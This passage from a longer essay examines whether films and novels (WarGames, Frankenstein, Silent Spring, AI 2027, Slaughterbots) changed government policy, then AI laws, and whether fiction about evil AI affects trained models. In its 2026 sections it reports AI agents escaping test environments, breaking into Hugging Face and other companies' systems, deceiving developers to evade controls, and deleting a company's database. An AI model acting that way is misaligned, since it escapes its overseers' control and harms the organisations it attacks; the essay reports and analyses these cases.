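The television film *The Day After* changed few Americans' views on arms policy, but its effect on Reagan could still have mattered. He watched a tape on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". Few claims about a story's influence have such good evidence that it deeply affected the decision-maker.

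It is harder to tell from the diary what Reagan decided. He concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Supporters of a bigger arsenal and supporters of disarmament could both have written that. In November the United States went ahead and put new missiles in Europe, the policy that many viewers expected the film to undermine. In January 1984 Reagan gave a noticeably friendlier speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

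Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons before he saw the film. He had proposed abolishing the same class of missiles in 1981, and in April 1982 he said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Other events may also have influenced him. Within weeks of his seeing the film, Vessey and the defence secretary briefed him on the real plan for nuclear war, and Reagan remarked in his memoir on how much it resembled the film. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, which practised the release of nuclear weapons and seems to have alarmed Soviet officials.

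The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, reports that Reagan called these events "really scary" when he learned how the Soviet side had reacted. It also quotes his memoir, where he says he had learned over three years that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. This change of mind best explains his friendlier tone, and he could not have got it from *The Day After*, which shows what happens to people in Kansas and Missouri and includes very little about fear in Moscow. The treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign it, and Gorbachev did not take office until 1985.

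The film may have strengthened a feeling that Reagan already had. In the popular story, the film had much more influence, and Reagan sent its director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying it had played a part in the arms agreement. Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

### Monsters in the laboratory

In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory to work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Vellucci warned that the researchers might produce an incurable disease or even a monster, and asked whether this was the answer to Dr Frankenstein's dream. The city then asked for a pause in the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, to study the question.

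After months of meetings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead. Cambridge adopted an ordinance in February 1977 that required researchers to follow the federal safety guidelines and some local precautions, and banned only the most dangerous class of experiments. The rules covered containment and monitoring, and owed little to the popular idea of *Frankenstein* as a warning against making the creature at all.

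The rules owed much more to biologists than to *Frankenstein*. Leading researchers had called for a pause in some experiments in 1974 and had discussed safeguards at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. The federal guidelines came out on the day of Vellucci's first hearing. Several Harvard scientists also opposed the laboratory, so the council already knew that experts were worried. Vellucci had feuded with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. The novel gave him a memorable line and perhaps a bigger audience, but the rules would probably have been much the same without it.

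In the British debate about research on human embryos, opponents of the research quoted *Frankenstein* and lost. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a bill banning such research, but the bill ran out of time. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

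The sociologist Michael Mulkay studied the debate and found that opponents often referred to Frankenstein and other science fiction. Supporters accused them of fantasy, but they too described an imagined future, in which research would prevent miscarriages and inherited diseases. Mulkay called this a rhetoric of hope, as opposed to the opponents' rhetoric of fear. Unlike the opponents, the supporters could also point to people who stood to benefit. Families affected by genetic disease lobbied Parliament, and a few days before the vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disorders.

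Warnock's committee chose the 14-day limit on embryo research because an embryo begins to form the first trace of a body at about that stage, and because a fixed number of days is easy to enforce. The limit was not meant as a concession to people who feared a Frankenstein, though it could look like one. The episode suggests that a hopeful story can influence policy more than a frightening one, especially when it involves real patients.

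### Frankenfood

Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times* in June 1992. The European Community had already passed its first law on releasing genetically modified organisms in April 1990, so the word could not have led to that law.

The case that the Frankenstein label influenced policy is stronger for later events, which came after the label had become popular. British newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein foods" in early 1999, and supermarkets hurried to remove genetically modified ingredients from their own products. From 1998 to 2004 European governments approved no new modified crops, and the European Union brought in strict rules on labelling and tracing.

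Europeans had other reasons to distrust official assurances about food. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The first large shipments of genetically modified soya from America arrived later that year, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell what they were buying. Labelling rules address that complaint directly, but they have no equivalent in *Frankenstein*, where nobody wants the creature.

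The nickname may have made the supermarkets more nervous, because being known for selling "Frankenstein food" is bad for a shop whatever the scientific evidence. A company can act on that fear within weeks, whereas a government takes years to pass a law and has to overcome objections from scientists and trading partners. Nicknames may therefore influence companies more than governments.

### A thriller about a virus

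Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, in which a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York, came out in late 1997. President Clinton read it and asked officials how realistic it was. Newspapers reported this in 1998, and the *New York Times* journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad gave a longer account in *Germs* (2001). In April 1998 Clinton met a group of scientists to discuss the threat, and the next month he announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines. In January 1999 he proposed spending $1.4 billion on protection against chemical and biological attacks.

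This closely resembles the story of Reagan and *WarGames*. Both presidents asked whether the plot could happen, and experts told both that the danger was real. Preston, like the writers of *WarGames*, had consulted specialists, so Clinton was partly asking experts to confirm what their colleagues had told a novelist.

The measures also fit the novel's lesson, because its characters need vaccines and medicines. But the government had begun preparing for such attacks before the book came out. A religious group killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, and Clinton signed a counterterrorism directive that June. In 1996 Congress funded training for American cities to respond to chemical and biological attacks. Iraq had also admitted to making biological weapons, and defectors had described a huge Soviet programme.

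Those events were enough to produce some increase in the budget. The novel may well have affected how much of it went to defense against biological weapons, since the more recent dangers had been nerve gas and truck bombs. Comparing budget drafts from before and after Clinton read the book could test this by showing whether the biological share rose while the chemical share did not.

### A town without birds

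Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about the harm pesticides do, opens with a short fable in which a blight falls on an American town, its animals sicken, its people die of unexplained illnesses, and no birds sing in spring. Carson then tells readers that the town does not exist but that each of its misfortunes had happened somewhere. The remaining chapters present her evidence, with more than fifty pages of references.

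The influence of Carson's *Silent Spring* is easy to document. In August 1962, after the *New Yorker* had published parts of the book, a reporter asked President Kennedy about pesticides. Kennedy said that officials were examining the matter, and he mentioned Carson. His science advisers reported in May 1963 that people had been generally unaware of how toxic pesticides were until the book appeared, and they recommended tighter controls.

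It is harder to say how much of this influence came from the fable, because readers got the fable and the evidence together. Kennedy's advisers needed the later chapters to judge whether Carson was right about the chemicals. Her opponents also used the fable against her. The chemical company Monsanto published a parody, "The Desolate Year", in which insects overrun an America without pesticides. Since either side could write a fable, a fable alone probably could not have settled the question.

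The US government banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972, ten years after *Silent Spring* was published. By then environmental lawyers had sued, researchers had linked DDT to thin eggshells in birds of prey, and an official had heard months of testimony. Nobody offered the book's opening fable as evidence in those hearings, and it would not have held up under cross-examination. It probably had its effect earlier, by persuading people to read a long book about chemistry.

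### Clarke's asteroid survey

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), an asteroid strikes northern Italy in 2077, and governments set up a project called Spaceguard to find any others on a dangerous path. In 1992 a NASA committee proposed a real search for asteroids and called it the Spaceguard Survey, crediting Clarke for the name.

Clarke's influence on the decision may have been small, even though the documents mention his story and the measure matches its lesson almost exactly. In 1980 a team of scientists had argued that an asteroid impact wiped out the dinosaurs, and in 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide missed the Earth by less than twice the distance to the Moon. In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study the danger. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth, and Congress then asked for a plan.

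NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the largest nearby asteroids in May 1998, the same month that the comet film *Deep Impact* opened. Given the earlier requests, the timing is weak evidence that the film influenced NASA. Clarke's novel has a better claim, because the scientists who designed the survey had read it and liked its solution. But borrowing a name from the novel is little evidence that it changed policy, and astronomers who had never heard of Clarke would still have proposed looking for asteroids with telescopes.

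### When stories seemed to matter

*WarGames* and *The Cobra Event* are the strongest cases of a story changing government policy. In both cases the president was receptive to this sort of story, experts confirmed the danger, and officials had a remedy readily available. Reagan was a former film actor who liked to retell plots, and Clinton was a keen reader of thrillers. The NSA had a draft ready within three months of Reagan's question, and Clinton's officials could add to existing programmes.

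*The Day After* also had a receptive viewer in Reagan, and the briefing on the war plan confirmed that its depiction of nuclear war was realistic. But Reagan and the campaigners, who both feared such a war, disagreed about how to prevent it. The campaigners wanted a freeze on weapons, while Reagan wanted a deterrent and a defence against missiles.

Stories appear to influence policy when they are least necessary. A leader who hears from experts that a danger is real, and who already has a remedy available, might well act without seeing any film. But a president has time for only some of the many real dangers, and a story can draw attention to one of them. Willis Ware's warning, for example, had been available for 16 years before Reagan asked his question.

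The record is also biased, because people don't tell anecdotes about stories that had no effect. Suppose 200 well-known novels and films each warn of a danger and none influences policy. If governments act on the same subject within two years in one case out of ten, for unrelated reasons, 20 of the stories will seem to have changed policy. Writers will retell those 20 and forget the other 180. The cases in this section all reached later writers through this kind of selection, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often stories change policy.

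A smaller bias in the other direction hides some real influence, because an official persuaded by a film may prefer to cite an intelligence report.

A fairer test would begin with every story a leader encountered, not just the famous ones. The Reagans watched several hundred films during his presidency, and the Reagan Library lists them. Researchers could pick out every film that warned about a public danger, before looking at what happened afterwards, and then search Reagan's papers for questions, meetings and orders in the months after each viewing. They could compare those months with similar periods before the viewing. If *WarGames* were the only film that led to anything, it would be a poor basis for a theory about how governments make policy.

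The table gives a verdict on each case.

| Story and decision | Met before the decision? | Mentioned at the time? | Fits the story's lesson? | Other causes enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*, computer security directive | Yes | Not in the draft or the released directive | Partly | Probably, but perhaps later | Probably brought it forward |
| *WarGames*, computer-crime law | Yes, but work began earlier | Yes | Partly | Yes | Useful example, perhaps some added speed |
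| *The World Set Free*, Szilard's secrecy | Yes | Yes, in a letter | Yes | Uncertain | Probably influenced him |
| *The World Set Free*, American bomb project | Szilard had read it | Not in the letter to Roosevelt | No | Yes | Little or no direct influence |
| *The Day After*, Reagan's arms control | Yes | Yes, in his diary | Unclear | Yes | Strengthened an existing view at most |
| *Frankenstein*, Cambridge gene-splicing rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Drew attention, little effect on the rules |
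| *Frankenstein*, British embryo law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Much quoted by the losing side |
| "Frankenfood", European crop rules | Not before the first law | Yes, in the later debate | Partly | Yes | May have moved shops more than law |
| *The Cobra Event*, biodefence spending | Yes, but preparations began earlier | Yes, in the press | Yes | Mostly | May have shifted priorities |
| Fable in *Silent Spring*, pesticide controls | Yes | The book, yes | Yes | The book's evidence was essential | Helped to win readers for the evidence |
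| *Rendezvous with Rama*, asteroid survey | Yes | Yes, for the name | Yes | Yes | Supplied the name, perhaps little else |

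## Have stories shaped AI law and policy?

Historians have to guess why officials rewrote a computer security directive in 1983. AI law is more recent, and many of the drafts, speeches and interviews behind it are public, so it is easier to tell whether politicians only quoted a story, believed it or let it change a rule. If a story did change a rule, the rule should contain something its drafters would not otherwise have written.

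### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law on robots. Its first recital (one of the reasons listed before the requests) names Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague, Čapek's robot and Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth whose statue comes to life. Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its official summary. A legal commentary, SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), joked that it was hard to tell whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislator.

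The resolution's requests reflect 21st-century concerns. Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots, a "black box" to record what each one did, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Liability fits one reading of *Frankenstein*, in which makers must answer for what they make. But Parliament modelled the insurance on car insurance, and it objected that existing law makes victims prove a defect. Lawmakers could see that problem without *Frankenstein*, because a defect is hard to prove when a machine has learned its behaviour after leaving the factory.

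Parliament made more interesting use of Asimov. It printed his laws of robotics in a footnote and explained in a recital that they "cannot be converted into machine code" and must therefore apply to the people who design, make and operate robots. Under the resolution's model licence, designers should build kill switches into the robots themselves.

One proposal did sound like science fiction. Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In April 2018 more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, blaming a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They may have been right about the source, but the idea also has a precedent outside fiction, since companies are legal persons. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood.

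The resolution had few other direct results. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports the reply that existing European rules on machinery, product safety and aviation already covered robots. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

### Politicians who mention the Terminator

Counting quotations can also mislead, because people often mention a story to reject it. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, asked whether AI would bring helpful robots to care for the old or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future". He then told the story of Prometheus, but said he totally rejected "this anti-scientific pessimism". His serious worries were surveillance and censorship, which neither story is about.

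Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was more sympathetic to the films. He opened a hearing in June 2025 by playing a clip from *The Matrix*, and said he was working on an AGI safety bill. He evidently had the bill in mind before he chose the clip, so the film helped him explain a position he already held. Congress has not passed such a law.

### A president watches Mission: Impossible

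The best-known claim that a film persuaded someone about AI concerns Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*). The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

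Reed allowed that Biden was already concerned, and other details in the report support this. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several gatherings.

The film opened in July 2023, which left very little time for it to prompt Biden's executive order. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) records that the government announced voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies on 21 July. The White House's fact sheet for that announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, mentions that officials were already developing an executive order. For the film to have prompted it, Biden would have had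 to see the film within days of its release and set officials to work at once. The case for *WarGames* is stronger because Reagan asked his question about that film before the drafting of his directive began.

The order's definition of the most worrying models includes those that, like the Entity, could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". But researchers had been looking for such behaviour before the film came out. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The film also does not explain why the order deals at length with privacy, civil rights, workers and labels for AI-generated content.

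*How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, calls the film's role "modest at best". Drezner suspects that the fake pictures affected Biden more, and that the film mainly affected Reed. He has written a book about zombies and international relations, so he is unlikely to dismiss this kind of claim out of hand. He lists headlines that, within days, presented an anecdote about a weekend's viewing as a cause of the order. Fortune (2023), for example, wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Drezner found that the articles under these headlines added no information about the order to what the Associated Press had reported.

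Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Even if the film had persuaded Biden, its effect on the rules would have lasted less than 15 months.

### A vice-president reads AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The story has two endings. In one, fear of a Chinese rival keeps the company racing, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant it as a forecast and published estimates to support it, but they wrote it as a story, with characters and suspense.

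In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat introduced his conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), by asking, among other things, when Skynet would be fully operational. Six days later he published another interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

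Vance's answer is good evidence that *AI 2027* reached someone powerful, but much weaker evidence that it persuaded him. He doubts a pause for the same reason that OpenBrain keeps going in the ending where everyone dies. Admirers of the scenario can reply that he did not dismiss a pause, which is notable in Washington, where people treat most new technologies as a contest with China. But he might have said the same before reading it, and nobody seems to have asked him then.

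Vance has encountered many other warnings, but in public his reading has had little connection to the government's AI policy. He named his investment firm Narya, after one of the three elven rings in Tolkien. In May 2026 he called Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which warns about AI, "very profound", according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026). Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet*, which portrays Vance as torn between the pope and Peter Thiel, notes that the encyclical refers to Tolkien. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily share new models with the government before release. Vance may have argued for something stronger in private.

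A sequel, *AI 2040*, shows that putting a detailed plan into a story gives opponents something specific to ridicule, unlike a list of risks. Its preferred plan is an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* finds this premise absurd and suggests that one absurdity may be reason enough to treat the whole scenario as absurd. That is a poor rule for judging a recommendation, since a reader can think the agreement unlikely and still think the danger real.

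### A film made for a treaty

The Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell made *Slaughterbots*, a film of about seven minutes, to support a ban on autonomous weapons, whereas *WarGames* was made to entertain. In the film, a salesman shows an audience palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. Later, unknown attackers use swarms of them to kill senators and students. Russell then appears as himself and tells viewers that there is still time to prevent this.

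Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, the same week that a UN group of government experts held its first formal meeting on such weapons. The film can't explain why the talks began, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had started in 2013 and countries had discussed the subject since 2014 under a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons.

The military analyst Paul Scharre objected that its plot requires governments to mass-produce tiny drones for massacres, fail to keep them from terrorists, and have no defence against them. All three assumptions are doubtful, though less so than in 2017, since armies in Ukraine have come to depend on cheap drones and have given them more autonomy. Scharre's objection also partly supports the campaigners, because if the danger depends on mass production, a ban on manufacture could reduce it even if a few people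 still built such drones in a garage.

In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for more consultations on autonomous weapons, and three voted against. But the talks in Geneva work by consensus, so a few military powers can block a treaty that most countries want. The experts there had a mandate to finish their work before a review conference in November 2026, but by that autumn, after twelve years of discussion, they had no binding agreement. Their draft text focuses on how much judgement and control people must keep over an attack, a question that comes from the laws of war. *Slaughterbots* barely addresses this question, because nobody in the film is trying to obey those laws.

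The film may still have helped campaigners recruit supporters or get into the newspapers, which would be a modest success but much less than its makers wanted. Similarly, the name "killer robots" seems to affect media coverage but not public support.

### What AI laws regulate

If stories had shaped the main AI laws, the laws should address the dangers in the stories. They do so in places.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, began in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT's success made those rules a central issue. The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", which means roughly that they could do large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, but it sets no number of deaths as a threshold for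 catastrophe. One recital mentions problems of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A code of practice from July 2025, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies and others, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

The Act also requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. Goethe's apprentice had no such way to stop his enchanted broom, but the drafters already had a precedent in European law, which has required emergency stops on factory machines since 1989.

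California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is more explicit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The third case resembles the plot of *The Terminator*. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and to report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of serious danger.

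The origins of these duties are documented. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. The group looked for lessons in the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet, and recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Several leading AI companies were already publishing safety plans, so the law partly made an existing practice compulsory.

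New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, though with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law | Does it cover loss of control? | How it defines catastrophe | Where its duties mainly come from |
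|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In a recital and in the code of practice | Large-scale harm, with no fixed number | Product-safety law, then expert advice on general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in its definitions | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | An expert report and companies' existing practice |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, closely following California | As in California, after amendment | California's law and an earlier New York bill |

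Fiction could still have influenced these laws indirectly. The experts who worry about machines escaping control grew up with films about it, and might have thought of the danger later without them. But they also have arguments and test results that don't depend on films, and legislators could take the idea from those.

These laws would largely not apply to Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator*. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Legislators guided by the film would surely have started with military systems.

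None of the three laws requires developers to state their objectives more carefully, as the monkey's paw might suggest, or limits how much power one company may gain from AI. They fit Cassandra's story best, because they require companies to disclose dangers and they protect employees who speak up. But financial regulators were protecting whistleblowers long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

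California's thresholds may also be too high to cover what has gone wrong so far. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are not reported to have hurt anyone and probably did less than a billion dollars of damage. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On the wording alone, lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Stories about AI have led people to expect either harmless machines or the end of the world, and a law with a threshold of 50 casualties leaves a similar gap between the two.

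### Do shared pictures of the future constrain governments?

Stories might influence policy by limiting what officials can imagine, an effect that no search for quotations would reveal. Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, institutionally backed picture of the future that a technology will bring. *The Stories We Govern By* applies the idea to the three camps described at the start and argues that their pictures of AI leave governments with too few options.

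Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev closely read one text from each of the three camps: a 2025 statement by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalised communities. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and how much people can still change. They found that all three texts treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, which is a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and a redistribution of power for the institute.

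This description of the three texts is fair, and it is useful because opponents in this debate seldom notice the habit they share. The argument is harder to extend from the texts to government. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to the AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and to Biden's order, which made the computing power used in training a trigger for regulation. They think both rest on the assumption that officials can know the risks of AI beforehand.

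There are simpler explanations. European regulators sorted medical devices into risk classes long before anyone worried about AI, so the AI Act may reflect their ordinary habits. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it is convenient for inspectors because developers can estimate it before training starts. To show that an imaginary was responsible, researchers would need a case in which officials rejected a workable alternative because it did not fit their picture of the future. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they cannot tell how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews as the next step. Because they studied only one text per camp, they also can't show how widely each camp shares its picture.

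Bakiner read 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that interest groups described the problem differently from one another and often disagreed with legislators about it. Bareis and Katzenbach found that official AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. If four such different governments share that belief, it is a better candidate for an imaginary (a collectively held vision of the future) than anything in *Frankenstein*. It also comes more from companies and ministries than from novelists. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) likewise argues that narratives about AI affect how people design and regulate it, but explicitly leaves out fictional ones.

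Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments rely less on speculation and more on recording what goes wrong and responding to it. They acknowledge, but do not resolve, the objection that the first catastrophe might leave nobody to respond. Within months of their writing, a good deal more had gone wrong.

### When real events supply the alarm

The year 2026 is a rough test of what stories contribute, because legislators no longer needed a film to picture an AI system escaping its developer. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. They cited agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Fifteen months earlier, Krishnamoorthi had referred to *The Matrix*.

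Real events deserve this priority because they can be evidence of how large the risk is. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI companies' controls are badly inadequate. Seeing *The Terminator* should not change her estimate, because Hollywood would have made the film whether or not this was true. But if an escape like July's is five times as likely when the controls are badly inadequate as when they are not, learning of it should raise her estimate to about 36 per cent.

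On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a much more ambitious bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

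MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the attack on Hugging Face, three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, and one in which a Meta model had hacked another company. The office complained that AI companies had promised to pause if their technology outran their safeguards but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. That was too sweeping, since OpenAI had announced in August that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and it ordered a wider pause by 25 September. But a large part of Sanders's complaint is that the companies themselves decide when to pause and resume.

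Other people used stories to explain the bill. In a newspaper column, Barbara Reynolds, a minister and former *USA Today* columnist, told readers that it would ban the kind of AI that could repeat what HAL did in *2001*. She also recalled Martin Luther King's 1963 warning that scientific power without spiritual guidance would become a Frankenstein. For readers who had never heard of an AI agent, HAL was probably a quicker explanation than a paragraph about test environments. But her column came after the bill, and the sponsors' summary contains no fictional AI.

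The incidents alone cannot justify the whole bill. They are good evidence that developers fail to contain the systems they are testing, which is a reason for inspections, better isolation and compulsory reporting. A permanent ban on superintelligence rests on a prediction about machines that do not exist yet. Some of the bill's supporters make that prediction as experts. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Voters who can't assess his reasons may draw on films they have seen to imagine how the hacking of a company could lead to such a catastrophe.

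Films do not help with definitions, however. Viewers of *The Terminator* can easily recognise Skynet, but an agency would have to decide which of next year's models were too capable. The bill's summary covers any AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that it describes systems already on sale.

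Trump had taken the opposite view the day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he also said that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. This is a simple example of framing, because if all AI is "super intelligence", a bill to ban superintelligence sounds like a bill to ban the chatbot on a voter's phone. It is unknown whether the new name has changed anyone's mind.

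A week later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press and others reported that the accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures resemble the way large companies handle their accounts, and no story in this debate ends with anything like them. If fear contributed to the accord, the summer's incidents and the executives' own warnings are enough to explain that fear.

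So far, alarming events have led to a voluntary accord, some pauses and several bills. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, expected politicians to wait for polling after the November elections because they did not know which way opinion was moving or what measures to ask for. Congress is alarmed but, unlike Reagan's officials after *WarGames*, has no agreed remedy, and another frightening film would not provide one.

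In late November 2026, after the elections, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and warned against a "handover" of society to AI. He was apparently reacting to a mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Common Dreams reports that Sanders responded by urging "the new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress could not wait until 2027. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not offered to stop or asked the government to stop him. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the alarm, saying that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the danger lay in the people who control the technology.

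Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. If Congress then passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

Fiction may still affect which real events alarm people. Agents that escape and conspire resemble a film plot, and they led to letters, bills and hearings. The agent that deleted a company's database and backups in April 2026 also did serious damage, but it looked like an office accident and had no comparable effect on Congress. The July incident was much larger and involved a break-in at another company, which may explain the whole difference. Researchers could test this by comparing incidents that did similar damage but differ in whether they resemble a well-known plot, and counting how often legislators mention each.

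## Do stories about evil AI change the systems trained on them?

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, including film plots, fan fiction, news reports and essays about machines that turn on people. Some researchers suspect that models pick up bad behaviour from this material. If they are right, stories could make AI more dangerous even if they don't change what people believe.

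### How a model could learn from a story

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into a helpful assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing them.

A model fresh from pretraining has no settled character. It can continue a love letter or a ransom note, and if a text opens with an AI whose owners want to shut it down, the model continues it much as similar texts do. Post-training teaches the model to behave as one particular assistant, but no developer can cover every situation. In situations that post-training missed, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

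Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. His example of risky text was a nonfiction blog post warning that powerful models will have bad goals. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small demonstration that models can apply statements in their training data to themselves. Researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

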